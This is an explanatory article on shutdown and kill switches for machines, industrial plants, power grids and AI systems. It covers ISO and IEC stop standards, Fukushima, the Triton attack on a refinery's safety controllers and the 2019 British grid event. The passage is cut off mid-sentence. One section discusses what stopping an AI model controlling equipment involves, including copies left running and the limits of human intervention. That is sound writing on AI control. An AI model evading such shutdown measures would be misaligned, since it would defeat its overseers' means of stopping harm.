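# Shutdown and kill switches for AI and networked physical systems

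## What it takes to stop a machine safely

A kill switch is any means for a person or authority to halt a system quickly. It can be a button on a machine, a command sent over a network, or a legal order together with the technology to carry it out. Factories have had kill switches for generations, and lawmakers and researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). How much control a switch gives depends a good deal on what else relies on the system, since software, machines and public infrastructure now rely on one another's output and halting one can disturb the others. In AI research, kill switches fall under "control". *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, uses that word for monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed.

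The emergency stop on a factory machine is the simplest case. If a conveyor belt catches a worker's sleeve, a colleague can hit the red button beside the belt to stop it, and the worker can pull free. This works because the danger is all in one place, someone who can see it can reach the button, and the conveyor is harmless once it stops.

*Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 13850, sets requirements for an emergency stop button. A single human action must trigger the stop, and the stop must override everything else the machine is doing. Once the machine has halted, no start command may take effect until a person resets the button by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

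ISO also requires designers to build the emergency stop so that nobody has to consider the effects before pressing it. The colleague at the conveyor can act without thinking because an engineer considered those effects when designing the machine. Few of the people who could switch off a power station or a widely used AI service can rely on that kind of preparation.

These rules exempt some machines because an emergency stop would not make them safer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes the same exception, because the button might not stop the machine any sooner or might not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. Both ISO and the EU also class the emergency stop as a backup, which may not replace guards and other safeguards. So engineers don't make it their main protection even in factories, where conditions for using an off switch are about as favorable as they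 get.

### Three ways to stop

A second standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines, including groups of machines that work together. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it as IEC 60204-1, and it sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. JVL, a maker of electric motors, reproduces the scheme in one of its manuals:

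- Category 0 removes power from the machine's moving parts at once. The machine then coasts, drops or grinds to a halt however physics dictates, so engineers describe this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on long enough to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, and then removes it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest in a controlled way, but leaves the power on afterwards.

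An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. JVL explains that the choice depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. ISO 13850 allows the same two categories.

Cutting the power at once is often not the safest way to stop a machine. Control Design's trade press article *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a rolling mill, where an abrupt power cut leaves dangerous tension behind. Similarly, if a magnetic chuck needs current to grip a metal workpiece, a power cut in the middle of a job lets the piece fly off. ISO therefore notes that chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop. The European Union extends the principle to accidental stops. When a machine loses its power supply or network connection, nothing it holds must fall or shoot out, and no hazardous situation must follow.

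Category 2 stops are useful in ordinary work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes industrial robots that go into a "monitored standstill" when a person walks into their space. Keeping the motors powered reduces wear on the switchgear and lets the robot resume sooner, and sensors monitor the area throughout. But a powered machine stays still only as long as its controls work, and in an emergency the controls may be what has gone wrong, which is a good reason not to use category 2 for emergency stops.

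### Safe states

Stopping a machine safely requires a safe state, the engineering term for a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. Engineers apply the term to simple machines and also to cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls physical equipment. A modern lift is a cyber-physical system because a computer tracks the position of the car and drives the motor accordingly.

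A lift's brake is fail-safe, meaning that it is designed to go to a safe state when a part fails. Springs press the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the lift is moving. If the power fails, a wire breaks or the computer fails, the magnet releases the brake and the springs clamp the car in place. Nobody has to detect the fault or respond to it. The passengers are then stuck, which is safe for an hour but not for a week. ISO's rule that an emergency stop must not get in the way of releasing trapped people covers the same kind of problem.

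An aircraft cannot safely shut down its engines and flight computers at 10,000 metres, and its nearest safe state is on a runway. Its essential controls therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working when a part fails. Airliners achieve this with spare computers and spare hydraulic lines. The crew can switch off the autopilot at any time, but only because they are ready to fly the aircraft themselves. They are the fallback, which is whatever takes over when someone removes the main controller. In other systems the fallback may be a simpler controller or an older system. If a system has to keep running, switching off its main controller is only about as safe as relying on the fallback.

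A lot of equipment falls between the lift and the aircraft. An automated car can stop, but not just anywhere, and its designers have to specify a "minimal risk condition" for it to reach. A chemical plant can have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the plant down when it reaches a physical limit, but the stopped plant may still need cooling for days. For equipment like this, "off" can mean several physical conditions, some much safer than others.

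### Coupling and complexity

The conveyor, the lift and the aircraft are each a single machine. When several machines are linked, the designer has to decide how much of the system one button should stop. ISO calls this the button's "span of control" and says it should cover the whole machine, except where stopping all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The European Union requires that, where machines work together, the stop controls can also halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. To avoid stopping too much or too little, the designer has to know how the parts affect one another.

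Sometimes nobody knows what it takes to stop a machine safely. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He classified systems by how complex the interactions between their parts are and how tightly those parts are coupled.

One dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one reaches the others before people can intervene. A loosely coupled system has slack, such as warehouse stock, spare time or a substitute supplier. The other dimension is interaction. Where interactions are linear, events follow an order that operators expect and can see. Where they are complex, parts affect each other in ways that no one planned and that operators can't understand at the time.

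Tightness of coupling and complexity of interaction are independent. Perrow's example of a system with tight coupling and linear interactions was a dam, while a university had loose coupling and complex interactions. Nuclear plants had both tight coupling and complex interactions. He thought serious accidents in such systems were "normal", meaning that they follow from how the system is built, however rarely they happen. He argued that tight coupling requires central command and drilled procedures because there is no time to improvise, but that complex interactions cause problems no procedure foresaw, so people on the spot need discretion. Perrow did not believe that one organisation could provide both central command and local discretion.

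Tight coupling shortens the time in which a kill switch can help and spreads the effects of the stop to everything connected to the machine. Complex interaction undermines ISO's approach, in which an engineer works out the consequences of a stop in advance, so the person at the switch has to guess what they will be.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage both dimensions well. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power and US Navy aircraft carriers, and found operations that looked like Perrow's worst case but had few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, a habit of reporting mistakes and, above all, a shifting chain of command. These organisations ran by rank in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. On a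 carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior.

The Berkeley reply answers Perrow's claim about organisation directly and fairly well, but it leaves open how much of the record was luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan pressed that question in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in an organisation that had seemed very reliable. The reply is also strongest where people can rehearse the stop. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft day after day, so they regularly practise halting and resuming. People mostly can't rehearse stopping the largest systems, at least not at full scale. The operators of a national grid, for example, can't black out the country for practice.

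### What "shutting down the AI" can mean

AI makes stopping a machine safely more complicated, since the software that gives the orders may be far from the equipment that carries them out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper on how AI could contribute to catastrophe, acknowledges that an operator can often switch a model off effectively by disconnecting it, revoking its permissions or shutting down its hardware. But it distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. It cites the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that harm can come from interactions among parts that are all working as designed.

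Suppose an AI model running in a data centre in one city sets how hard the compressors should work in a refrigerated warehouse in another. "Shut down the AI" could then mean any of four things.

If someone stops the model's computation, the warehouse receives no new instructions. The compressors then either keep running at their last setting or switch to a default, depending on what the installer chose. Any other running copies of the model continue.

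Someone could cut the model's access to the equipment by cancelling its credentials or unplugging the link. The model could no longer control anything in this building, but it would keep running, perhaps for a thousand other customers, so there would be little disruption elsewhere. The compressors would still need something else to control them.

Someone could stop the equipment, regardless of who or what was controlling it, but the food would begin to warm, limiting how long the equipment could stay off. A connected model could also still send a restart command, so a rule like ISO's, that no start command takes effect before a manual reset, matters more with automated control than it did with a human operator.

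Someone could instead cut power to the whole site, which would stop the compressors but not the model in the other city. It would also shut off the lights, the ventilation, the gas alarms and the screens staff use to monitor the site, unless these have their own power supply.

People who call for an off switch don't always specify which of these they mean, and the differences are large. Another option is to tell the model to pause but leave its access in place. This resembles a category 2 stop, because everything stays still only as long as the controller keeps following the stop command.

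Someone also has to choose what a machine does when it stops receiving instructions. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no valid signal arrives within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must have a link to a human supervisor, who may start them, stop them or send them to a safe position, but only while able to see where they are working, directly or through cameras. The machines must not run unless that link is active. This rule is sensible for a driverless tractor, which can stand in a field, but a refrigeration compressor that stopped whenever its internet connection dropped would let a lot of food spoil.

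### Four questions about any stop

Behind the common remark that one can always pull the plug, Sienicki and Sienicki find three assumptions. They also note that any plan for intervention has to settle who can authorise it, a point that deserves equal standing with the other three. As questions, they run:

1. Can people recognise the danger in time?
2. Is the dangerous activity confined to parts that they can reach?
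3. Can they interrupt it without creating a greater hazard?
4. Who holds the switch?

The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements, and it presents its formula for the capacity to intervene only as a way of organising the factors. The questions are still useful because they can have different answers for the same system, and a good answer to one doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

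The paper describes stopping a machine in time as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Every step takes time, and automatic limits can save some of it by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, as the lift brake does. A late stop may still prevent further damage, but it does nothing about outputs that other people or machines have already acted on. Reach becomes a problem when several copies of a model are running or when the activity crosses from one organisation into another. An independent backup can keep a service going while operators stop the main system, but if the backup is a copy of the faulty system, they have to find it and switch it off too.

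The third question is mostly about dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to bring itself to do it, because it has no workable alternative. Shutdown may become even more disruptive as staff forget how they used to do the work. Independent fallbacks and rehearsed handovers reduce that disruption.

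Deciding who holds the switch is simple for the conveyor, because the colleague beside the belt sees the danger, has the right to press the button and loses nothing by pressing it. In the refrigerated warehouse, these advantages are split between different people. The company that runs the model can stop it in seconds but can't see the compressors. The night staff can see the compressors but may have no access to the model, and they will have to explain the spoiled food in the morning.

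## Plant shutdown systems: Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 and the Triton attack of 2017

In the refrigerated warehouse, the people who could see the danger weren't the ones who could stop the model. Oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations avoid this problem by making their most urgent shutdowns automatic. If the pressure in a tank is rising toward the point where the steel splits, there may be no time for anyone to notice, call the control room and agree on what to do. A safety instrumented system measures the pressure and cuts off the flow by itself, which engineers call a trip.

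### From sensor to valve

The sensors, logic and valves of a safety instrumented system act in sequence. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, her lecture notes for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, follows one trip on a pressurised tank:

1. A pressure transmitter on the tank sends its reading to the logic solver, a controller reserved for safety work.
2. The logic solver compares the reading with a limit called "high high". A lower limit, called "high", only sets off an alarm, which gives the operators a chance to fix the problem themselves.
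3. Above the "high high" limit, the logic solver sends an "off" signal to a small electrically operated valve. That valve changes position, and the large shutdown valve closes.

A spring can close the shutdown valve. The trip command cuts the current, so a power cut or a broken wire also closes the valve, much as it applies the brake on a lift.

Large plants have several of these systems that act in sequence. On the offshore platforms that Lundteigen describes, a process shutdown system first closes valves and stops machinery around the affected equipment but leaves the electricity on. If that isn't enough, an operator can start an emergency shutdown from a screen, a panel or one of the buttons around the plant. A confirmed fire or gas leak can also start it automatically. The emergency system stops the main generators, partly to keep sparks away from leaking gas, and starts a backup. When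 the crew is preparing to abandon the platform, it also disconnects the batteries after a delay, which leaves the platform without any power.

Fail-safe design means that a harmless fault can stop a healthy plant, which engineers call a spurious trip. *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a lecture summary from the same university, lists avoiding such trips as one of the two main functions of a safety instrumented system, alongside acting when there is real danger. Spurious trips mostly cost money, but stopping and restarting a large plant without warning can also be risky.

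### Separate from the control system

A plant also has an ordinary control system, which continuously adjusts valves and pumps to keep the process steady. The shutdown system has its own sensors and computers because a failure of the control system may be what puts the tank in danger. If the two systems shared a computer, one fault could drive the pressure up and disable the protection against it.

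For this reason, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its older guidance, treats the control system as a possible cause of accidents and gives it no credit as a protection. HSE wrote this guidance when parts of the main international standard were still in draft. It doesn't let a plant claim that its control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

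According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, separation also lets engineers change the control software without altering the safety functions, which helps with cyber security, and gives them less to analyse when they check the safety system. The requirement for separation covers sensors, valves and wiring as well as the logic solver. Designs range from "air gapped", with no connection between the two systems, to "common".

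Separation is often only partial. Lundteigen notes that two shutdown systems may share a large valve for practical reasons, if each has its own small valve to operate it. Railway signalling has no such separation, because the same equipment runs the trains in normal operation and keeps them from colliding.

### How often a trip will fail

A shutdown valve may stay open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it seizes during that time, it looks the same as a working valve. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and people discover it only when they test the valve or need it to close.

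The IEC sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems. The levels apply to each safety function, such as "close this valve when the pressure is too high". If the plant needs the function no more than once a year on average, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it:

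| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

For functions that a machine needs more often, the IEC uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen warns that a higher SIL doesn't always mean more safety, since the equipment is more complex and may stop production more often. Process plants usually use SIL 1 or 2 and rely on several systems. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it has no other system to back it up.

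The calculation for a single channel (one sensor, logic solver and valve in a row) is short. Suppose that the channel suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ of one per million hours and that technicians test it every τ = 8,760 hours, which is once a year. Just after a successful test, the chance that it has failed is zero. After t hours the chance is about λt, so it climbs steadily to 0.00876 just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

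λτ / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

This channel would fail about once in 230 demands, which is within SIL 2. Testing it twice as often would halve its probability of failure, and skipping a year's test would double it. By comparison, HSE's guidance assumes that an operator responding to an alarm typically gets it wrong one time in ten, and it allows no better than one in a hundred even with exceptional care in design and training.

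The obvious improvement is to add a second, identical channel, with either one able to trip the plant. The trip then fails only if both channels have failed. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.000026. This is one failure in 39,000 demands, which would reach SIL 4 with ordinary parts.

The result depends on the channels failing independently, and they often don't. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of two shutdown valves that both fail to close because they have the same undersized actuator. Channels may also share a room, a software design or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call these common-cause failures and usually account for them with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that also disables the other channel. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1%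 to 10%.

With β at 10%, Vatn's formula adds a common-cause part, which behaves like a single channel, to an independent part:

βλτ / 2 + [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 ≈ 0.000438 + 0.000021 ≈ 0.00046

Duplicating the channel makes the trip about ten times as reliable, compared with 170 times if the channels were independent. Common causes account for 95% of the remaining failure probability. A third identical channel would hardly help, because this model assumes that a common cause disables every channel at once. Vatn considers that assumption often unrealistic and presents a Norwegian method that halves the common-cause part for three channels. Even so, the designer gains more from making the channels different than from adding copies. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist that gives credit for separate cables and different technologies.

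Lundteigen shows the same effect in a complete trip function with three sensors, of which two must agree, one logic solver and two valves. She calculates a failure probability of 0.00075 without common-cause failures and 0.0022 with them. According to her own table, this moves the function from SIL 3 to SIL 2, though her text puts both figures in SIL 2. The valves contribute about two-thirds of the total. HSE likewise says the parts that physically carry out the trip are frequently the least reliable.

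Vatn points out that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, such as wear and corrosion, so these figures leave out design errors, software bugs and bad procedures. Lundteigen expects such mistakes to contribute more to real failures than wear does. Her example is a working smoke detector installed where smoke never reaches it.

The formula also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the figure of 0.00046 gives no indication of how likely one is. An attack can't simply be added as an extra failure rate, because the calculation assumes that failures occur at random, independently of when the plant needs the trip. An attacker can disable both channels on the same afternoon, just after the annual test, and then cause the emergency that the trip was meant to stop.

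### Fukushima Daiichi

HSE's guidance calls a protective action passive if its effect lasts without further help, as when a spring closes a valve. Emergency cooling is active because it has to keep running for the plant to remain safe. Active protection depends heavily on supplies such as electricity, compressed air and water, so HSE counts those supplies as part of the safety system and expects them to be comparably reliable.

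A plant's safe state determines which kind of shutdown system it needs. Lundteigen says the typical safe state for an oil or gas facility is shutdown. Some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let the reaction run out of control. For a nuclear power plant, Lundteigen says the safe state includes a cooling system that keeps running.

On 11 March 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was running Units 1 to 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. It had already shut down Units 4 to 6 for inspection. A powerful earthquake struck at 14:46, and the shaking triggered an automatic shutdown of the three running reactors, as designed. According to TEPCO's *Accident Review*, all of their control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the nuclear chain reaction, went into the cores.

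Control rods stop atoms from splitting, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and continue to give off heat. No switch can turn this decay heat off. The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner found a simple approximation for it:

P / P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's heat output before the trip, t is the time since the trip and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that produced 2,400 megawatts of heat and had run for a year, the results are:

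- One hour after the trip, decay heat is about 1% of full power, or 24 megawatts.
- After one day, it is about 0.4%, or 11 megawatts.
- After a week, it is still over 0.2%, or nearly 6 megawatts.

Even a small percentage of a reactor's full power is a lot of heat. At atmospheric pressure, 24 megawatts boils away almost 40 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is eventually uncovered and overheats. The heat also falls off slowly, so waiting a few hours doesn't solve the problem. The trip had cut the heat output by about 99% within an hour, but the plant's safety then depended on pumps to remove the rest.

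When the earthquake cut the station off from the grid, the emergency diesel generators started automatically and kept the cooling pumps running. The tsunami then flooded the generators and the seawater pumps that carried the heat to the ocean.

The Japanese government's account, published by the Prime Minister's Office in June 2011, describes how Unit 3 lost its remaining protection. The wave also soaked the unit's electrical switchgear, and the unit lost all alternating current. Its batteries stayed dry, though, and could still operate the valves of a backup cooling system that used the reactor's own steam to pump water. Operators restarted that system at 16:03, and it ran until 11:36 the next morning. By then, almost 21 hours after the shutdown, a 2,400-megawatt reactor would still have been producing about 11 megawatts of heat.

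The fuel in Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted. According to lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, all three containment vessels were breached and hydrogen escaped. The reactors also released radioactive material, and the authorities evacuated the surrounding area. TEPCO attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

In terms of the reliability calculation, the tsunami was a common cause of failure. A spare diesel generator protects well against one engine failing to start, but much less against water that reaches both engines. The nuclear industry had known about this kind of failure for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the industry with leading work on the subject and date the first guideline on modelling it to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

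The investigators looked at why the station was unprepared for a flood that size. The director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". According to NucNet, he found that plant operators accepted the assumption and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission was harsher, calling the accident "manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. Improving the trip would not have corrected the assumption or the collusion.

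The trips reduced the load on the cooling systems from thousands of megawatts of heat to tens. The same earthquake and tsunami affected four other nuclear plants along the coast to varying degrees, and according to ICTP, operators safely shut down every reactor that had been running there. Successful shutdowns like these rarely get their own investigation, so the well-known accidents probably make automatic trips look worse than they are.

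### Triton

Six years later, attackers targeted the shutdown system of a refinery outside the United States. Their malware, which security researchers named Triton or Trisis, reached safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. American prosecutors didn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. According to Fortune (2022), the site worked with sulfur, which created a risk of explosion.

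The main official account is an indictment that a US grand jury returned in June 2021 and prosecutors unsealed in March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises it. Prosecutors allege that the attackers had access to the refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The attackers could then have damaged the refinery and injured people nearby.

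According to the prosecutors, this was avoided because Triton caused a fault in the safety system. The controllers responded by shutting the refinery down twice. Engineers call these spurious trips, because the malware had set them off and the process had not crossed a safety limit. Plants normally put up with such fail-safe behaviour as an expensive nuisance, but here it brought the refinery to a safe state while someone was tampering with its protection.

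That is evidence for fail-safe design, but only weak evidence that a programmable safety system can withstand an attack. If the prosecutors are right about the aim, the attackers caused the shutdowns by mistake, and more carefully written malware might have left the refinery running without protection. The second shutdown is also worrying, because the refinery must have restarted after the first one, presumably before anyone had found and removed the malware. A manual reset, like the one ISO requires after an emergency stop, makes a person responsible for the restart but doesn't ensure that the person knows why the plant stopped.

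The indictment charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, with one count each of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to do so, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two carry a maximum sentence of 20 years each, and the third a maximum of five. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the group studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. None of these allegations has been proven in court. SecurityWeek reported that the group remained active after the refinery attack and targeted sites in other regions with different safety systems.

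### Trips without software

HSE had recognised part of this danger long before Triton, warning in its guidance that a remote link for diagnosing faults could create danger by changing the software or settings of a safety function. HSE asks plants to justify having such a link, control who can use it and protect the safety functions from unauthorised changes. The same concern applies to any stop that works over a network, including the remote disabling of solar inverters.

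The guidance also favours simple technology over complex and recommends that plants back up electronic systems with different kinds of protection. The standard example is a mechanical relief valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, so it has no software to alter and needs no electricity. Where a plant uses an electronic trip to stop a motor, HSE says it is normally practicable to wire the trip signal directly to the switch that cuts the motor's power, rather than through a programmable motor controller.

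Hardwired logic also seems somewhat less prone to common-cause failure. Among the estimates Lundteigen reproduces from a Norwegian data handbook, β is 3% for hardwired safety logic, 5% for programmable safety systems and 7% for standard industrial controllers. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement and don't cover sabotage.

A relief valve can do only one job, however, while a programmable system can detect a gas leak at the other end of a plant, stop the ventilation and start the fire pumps. Replacing software with springs and relays also wouldn't have helped at Fukushima, where the reactors had shut down correctly but needed power for the cooling pumps.

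## Power grids that disconnect to survive: Great Britain in 2019 and Iberia in 2025

Fukushima Daiichi needed its diesel generators because the earthquake had cut it off from the power grid. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks also depend on the grid, as do most power stations, which need outside electricity to start up. A refinery can shut down completely when something goes wrong, since its customers can buy fuel elsewhere for a while. A country can't manage without its grid for long, so engineers design grids to shut down in part. Automatic switches disconnect damaged lines, faulty generators and, as a last resort, some customers, so that everyone else keeps power.

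Automatic switches that disconnect part of the grid kept the rest running in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, although trainloads of passengers were stranded. The switches also operated in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but the whole mainland of both countries still lost power.

### Why operators have only seconds

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to generate as much as customers are using at every moment. The grid's frequency shows how well the two match. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current per second, and large steam, gas and hydroelectric generators spin in step with that frequency. If customers draw more power than the stations produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. If the stations produce too much, the frequency rises.

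How fast it falls follows from school physics. A spinning mass holds kinetic energy E = ½Jω², where J is its moment of inertia and ω its speed of rotation. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, the machines give up their energy at that rate:

ΔP = Jω × (rate of change of ω)

Jω is the same as 2E/ω, and the frequency is proportional to ω. With a nominal frequency f₀, this gives:

initial rate of frequency change = ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

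Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 200 gigawatt-seconds in its spinning machines and loses a 1,000-megawatt power station. The frequency starts to fall at 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would take under ten seconds to reach 48.8 Hz, the point at which Britain starts cutting off customers. With half the stored energy, it would take under five seconds.

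Batteries and power stations with spare capacity normally slow a fall in frequency by automatically adding power, but they need a moment to respond. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), an explainer from the Texas grid operator, warns that if the grid has little inertia (energy stored in spinning machines), the frequency may reach the load-shedding limit before these reserves can act. It lists the inertia of wind turbines, solar panels and batteries as zero.

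### Relays and load shedding

A protection relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point on the grid and opens a switch when the reading crosses a limit. When lightning strikes a power line, for example, relays disconnect the line before the surge of current can damage it.

Many small generators have relays that protect against another danger. If a neighbourhood's network is disconnected from the main grid, a generator that keeps feeding it can make it unsafe. The relay therefore disconnects the generator if the frequency changes fast enough to suggest that this has happened. On some older British generators the limit was 0.125 Hz per second, the rate in the example above. The relay responds only to its own reading, which doesn't show whether the rest of the grid can spare the generator.

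Load shedding protects the grid as a whole by disconnecting some users. In Britain, the first block of customers loses power when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and more blocks follow if it keeps falling, according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, the company that balanced the British grid at the time. Each block is 5%, 7.5% or 10% of demand. In England and Wales the blocks can add up to 60% of winter demand, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. Local network companies choose the circuits in advance, and nobody has to approve the disconnection when it happens, which is too fast for a person to do so.

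### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on a Friday, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Relays disconnected the line in less than a tenth of a second, and it was back in service 20 seconds later. Lightning had hit other lines that afternoon without doing harm.

This time, the grid also lost power from three other sources within about a second. Around 150 megawatts of small generators disconnected, which National Grid ESO expected after a strike like this. Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm, cut its output by 737 megawatts because its turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the disturbance. At the Little Barford gas power station, the speed sensors on a steam turbine gave conflicting readings and the turbine shut itself down, removing another 244 megawatts.

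The total loss was about 1,130 megawatts, and National Grid ESO had reserves for 1,000. Ofgem found that ESO had reduced the output of a group of power stations to 969 megawatts that day, so that losing them wouldn't make the frequency fall faster than 0.125 Hz per second. The actual loss made it fall faster than that. The sensitive relays then disconnected another 350 to 430 megawatts of small generators, which were working normally on networks still connected to the grid.

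The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency recovered slightly for half a minute. But with Little Barford's steam turbine stopped, steam pressure rose and made one of the station's gas turbines shut down as well. More small generators disconnected when the frequency fell to 49 Hz. By then National Grid ESO was using all of its automatic reserves, and 76 seconds after the lightning strike the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz.

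Load shedding disconnected 1.15 million customers and 892 megawatts of demand, according to Ofgem. National Grid ESO had earlier reported 1.1 million customers and 931 megawatts. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second. About nine seconds after the disconnection, staff at Little Barford manually shut down the second gas turbine because of concerns about the steam pressure. That was the right decision for the power station, and the grid could now absorb the loss. The frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning strike, and every customer had power again by 17:37.

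The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that load shedding saved the system from complete collapse. The claim can't be tested directly, but it is hard to dispute because the frequency was still falling with the reserves used up.

The network companies cut off 892 megawatts of demand, but the load on the national transmission system fell by only about 350 megawatts. Ofgem infers that roughly 550 megawatts of small generation was lost at the same time, for reasons it couldn't fully establish. Part of the difficulty is that one local circuit can serve both customers and generators. Ofgem found that some network companies had cut off generators that were supplying reserve power to the grid.

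Ofgem estimates that Britain lost 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts of small generation over the whole event, possibly more than it lost from the large power stations. The network companies weren't monitoring the small generators in real time. Control room operators could plan for losing a large power station, but they had no good way to plan for thousands of relays whose settings they didn't know.

### The trains that would not restart

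The worst disruption was on the railways, and it came mostly from trains' on-board protection rather than from load shedding. Certain commuter trains around London shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Rail standards set a lower limit of 47 Hz for the power supply but require trains to run normally only between 49 and 51 Hz, and Ofgem thinks the protection settings came from this narrower range.

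Ofgem counted 29 trains that shut down. Drivers could restart some, but 22 had locked themselves out and needed a technician. National Grid ESO had reported about 60, half of which needed a technician. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, at least one of which was stuck behind the others. Train companies fully cancelled 371 services and partly cancelled 220 more.

A stopped train, like a stopped lift, is safe only in a limited sense, and it also blocks the trains behind it. The lockout resembles the manual reset that ISO requires after an emergency stop. A manual reset makes sense when someone may have an arm in the machine, but here the danger to the trains' electrical equipment had passed within minutes. Requiring one turned a brief dip in frequency into an evening of cancellations. The remedy was a software update that lets the trains reset automatically.

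Other services did better if their backup power worked. Two hospitals that lost power through load shedding switched to their own generators. At some water pumping stations, the backup power failed to connect automatically, which disrupted the water supply to several thousand customers.

Restarting a grid also needs more coordination than restarting a machine, because each reconnected customer adds to the load. Two network companies reconnected customers before National Grid ESO told them to, which Ofgem said could have jeopardised the recovery. The two companies agreed to pay a total of £1.5 million, and the owners of Hornsea 1 and Little Barford paid £4.5 million each. Ofgem also criticised National Grid ESO for letting both generators reconnect before anyone knew why they had failed, much as the refinery in the Triton case had restarted after its first unexplained shutdown.

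### Iberia, 28 April 2025

In 2019 the British grid had too little generation, so its frequency fell. The Iberian collapse in 2025 began with high voltage. Voltage is harder to manage centrally than frequency because it differs from place to place.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line does both, supplying reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbing it in proportion to the square of its current. A line carrying little current therefore supplies more than it absorbs, and its voltage rises. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that this is expected on a sunny day, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and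 long-distance lines carry less.

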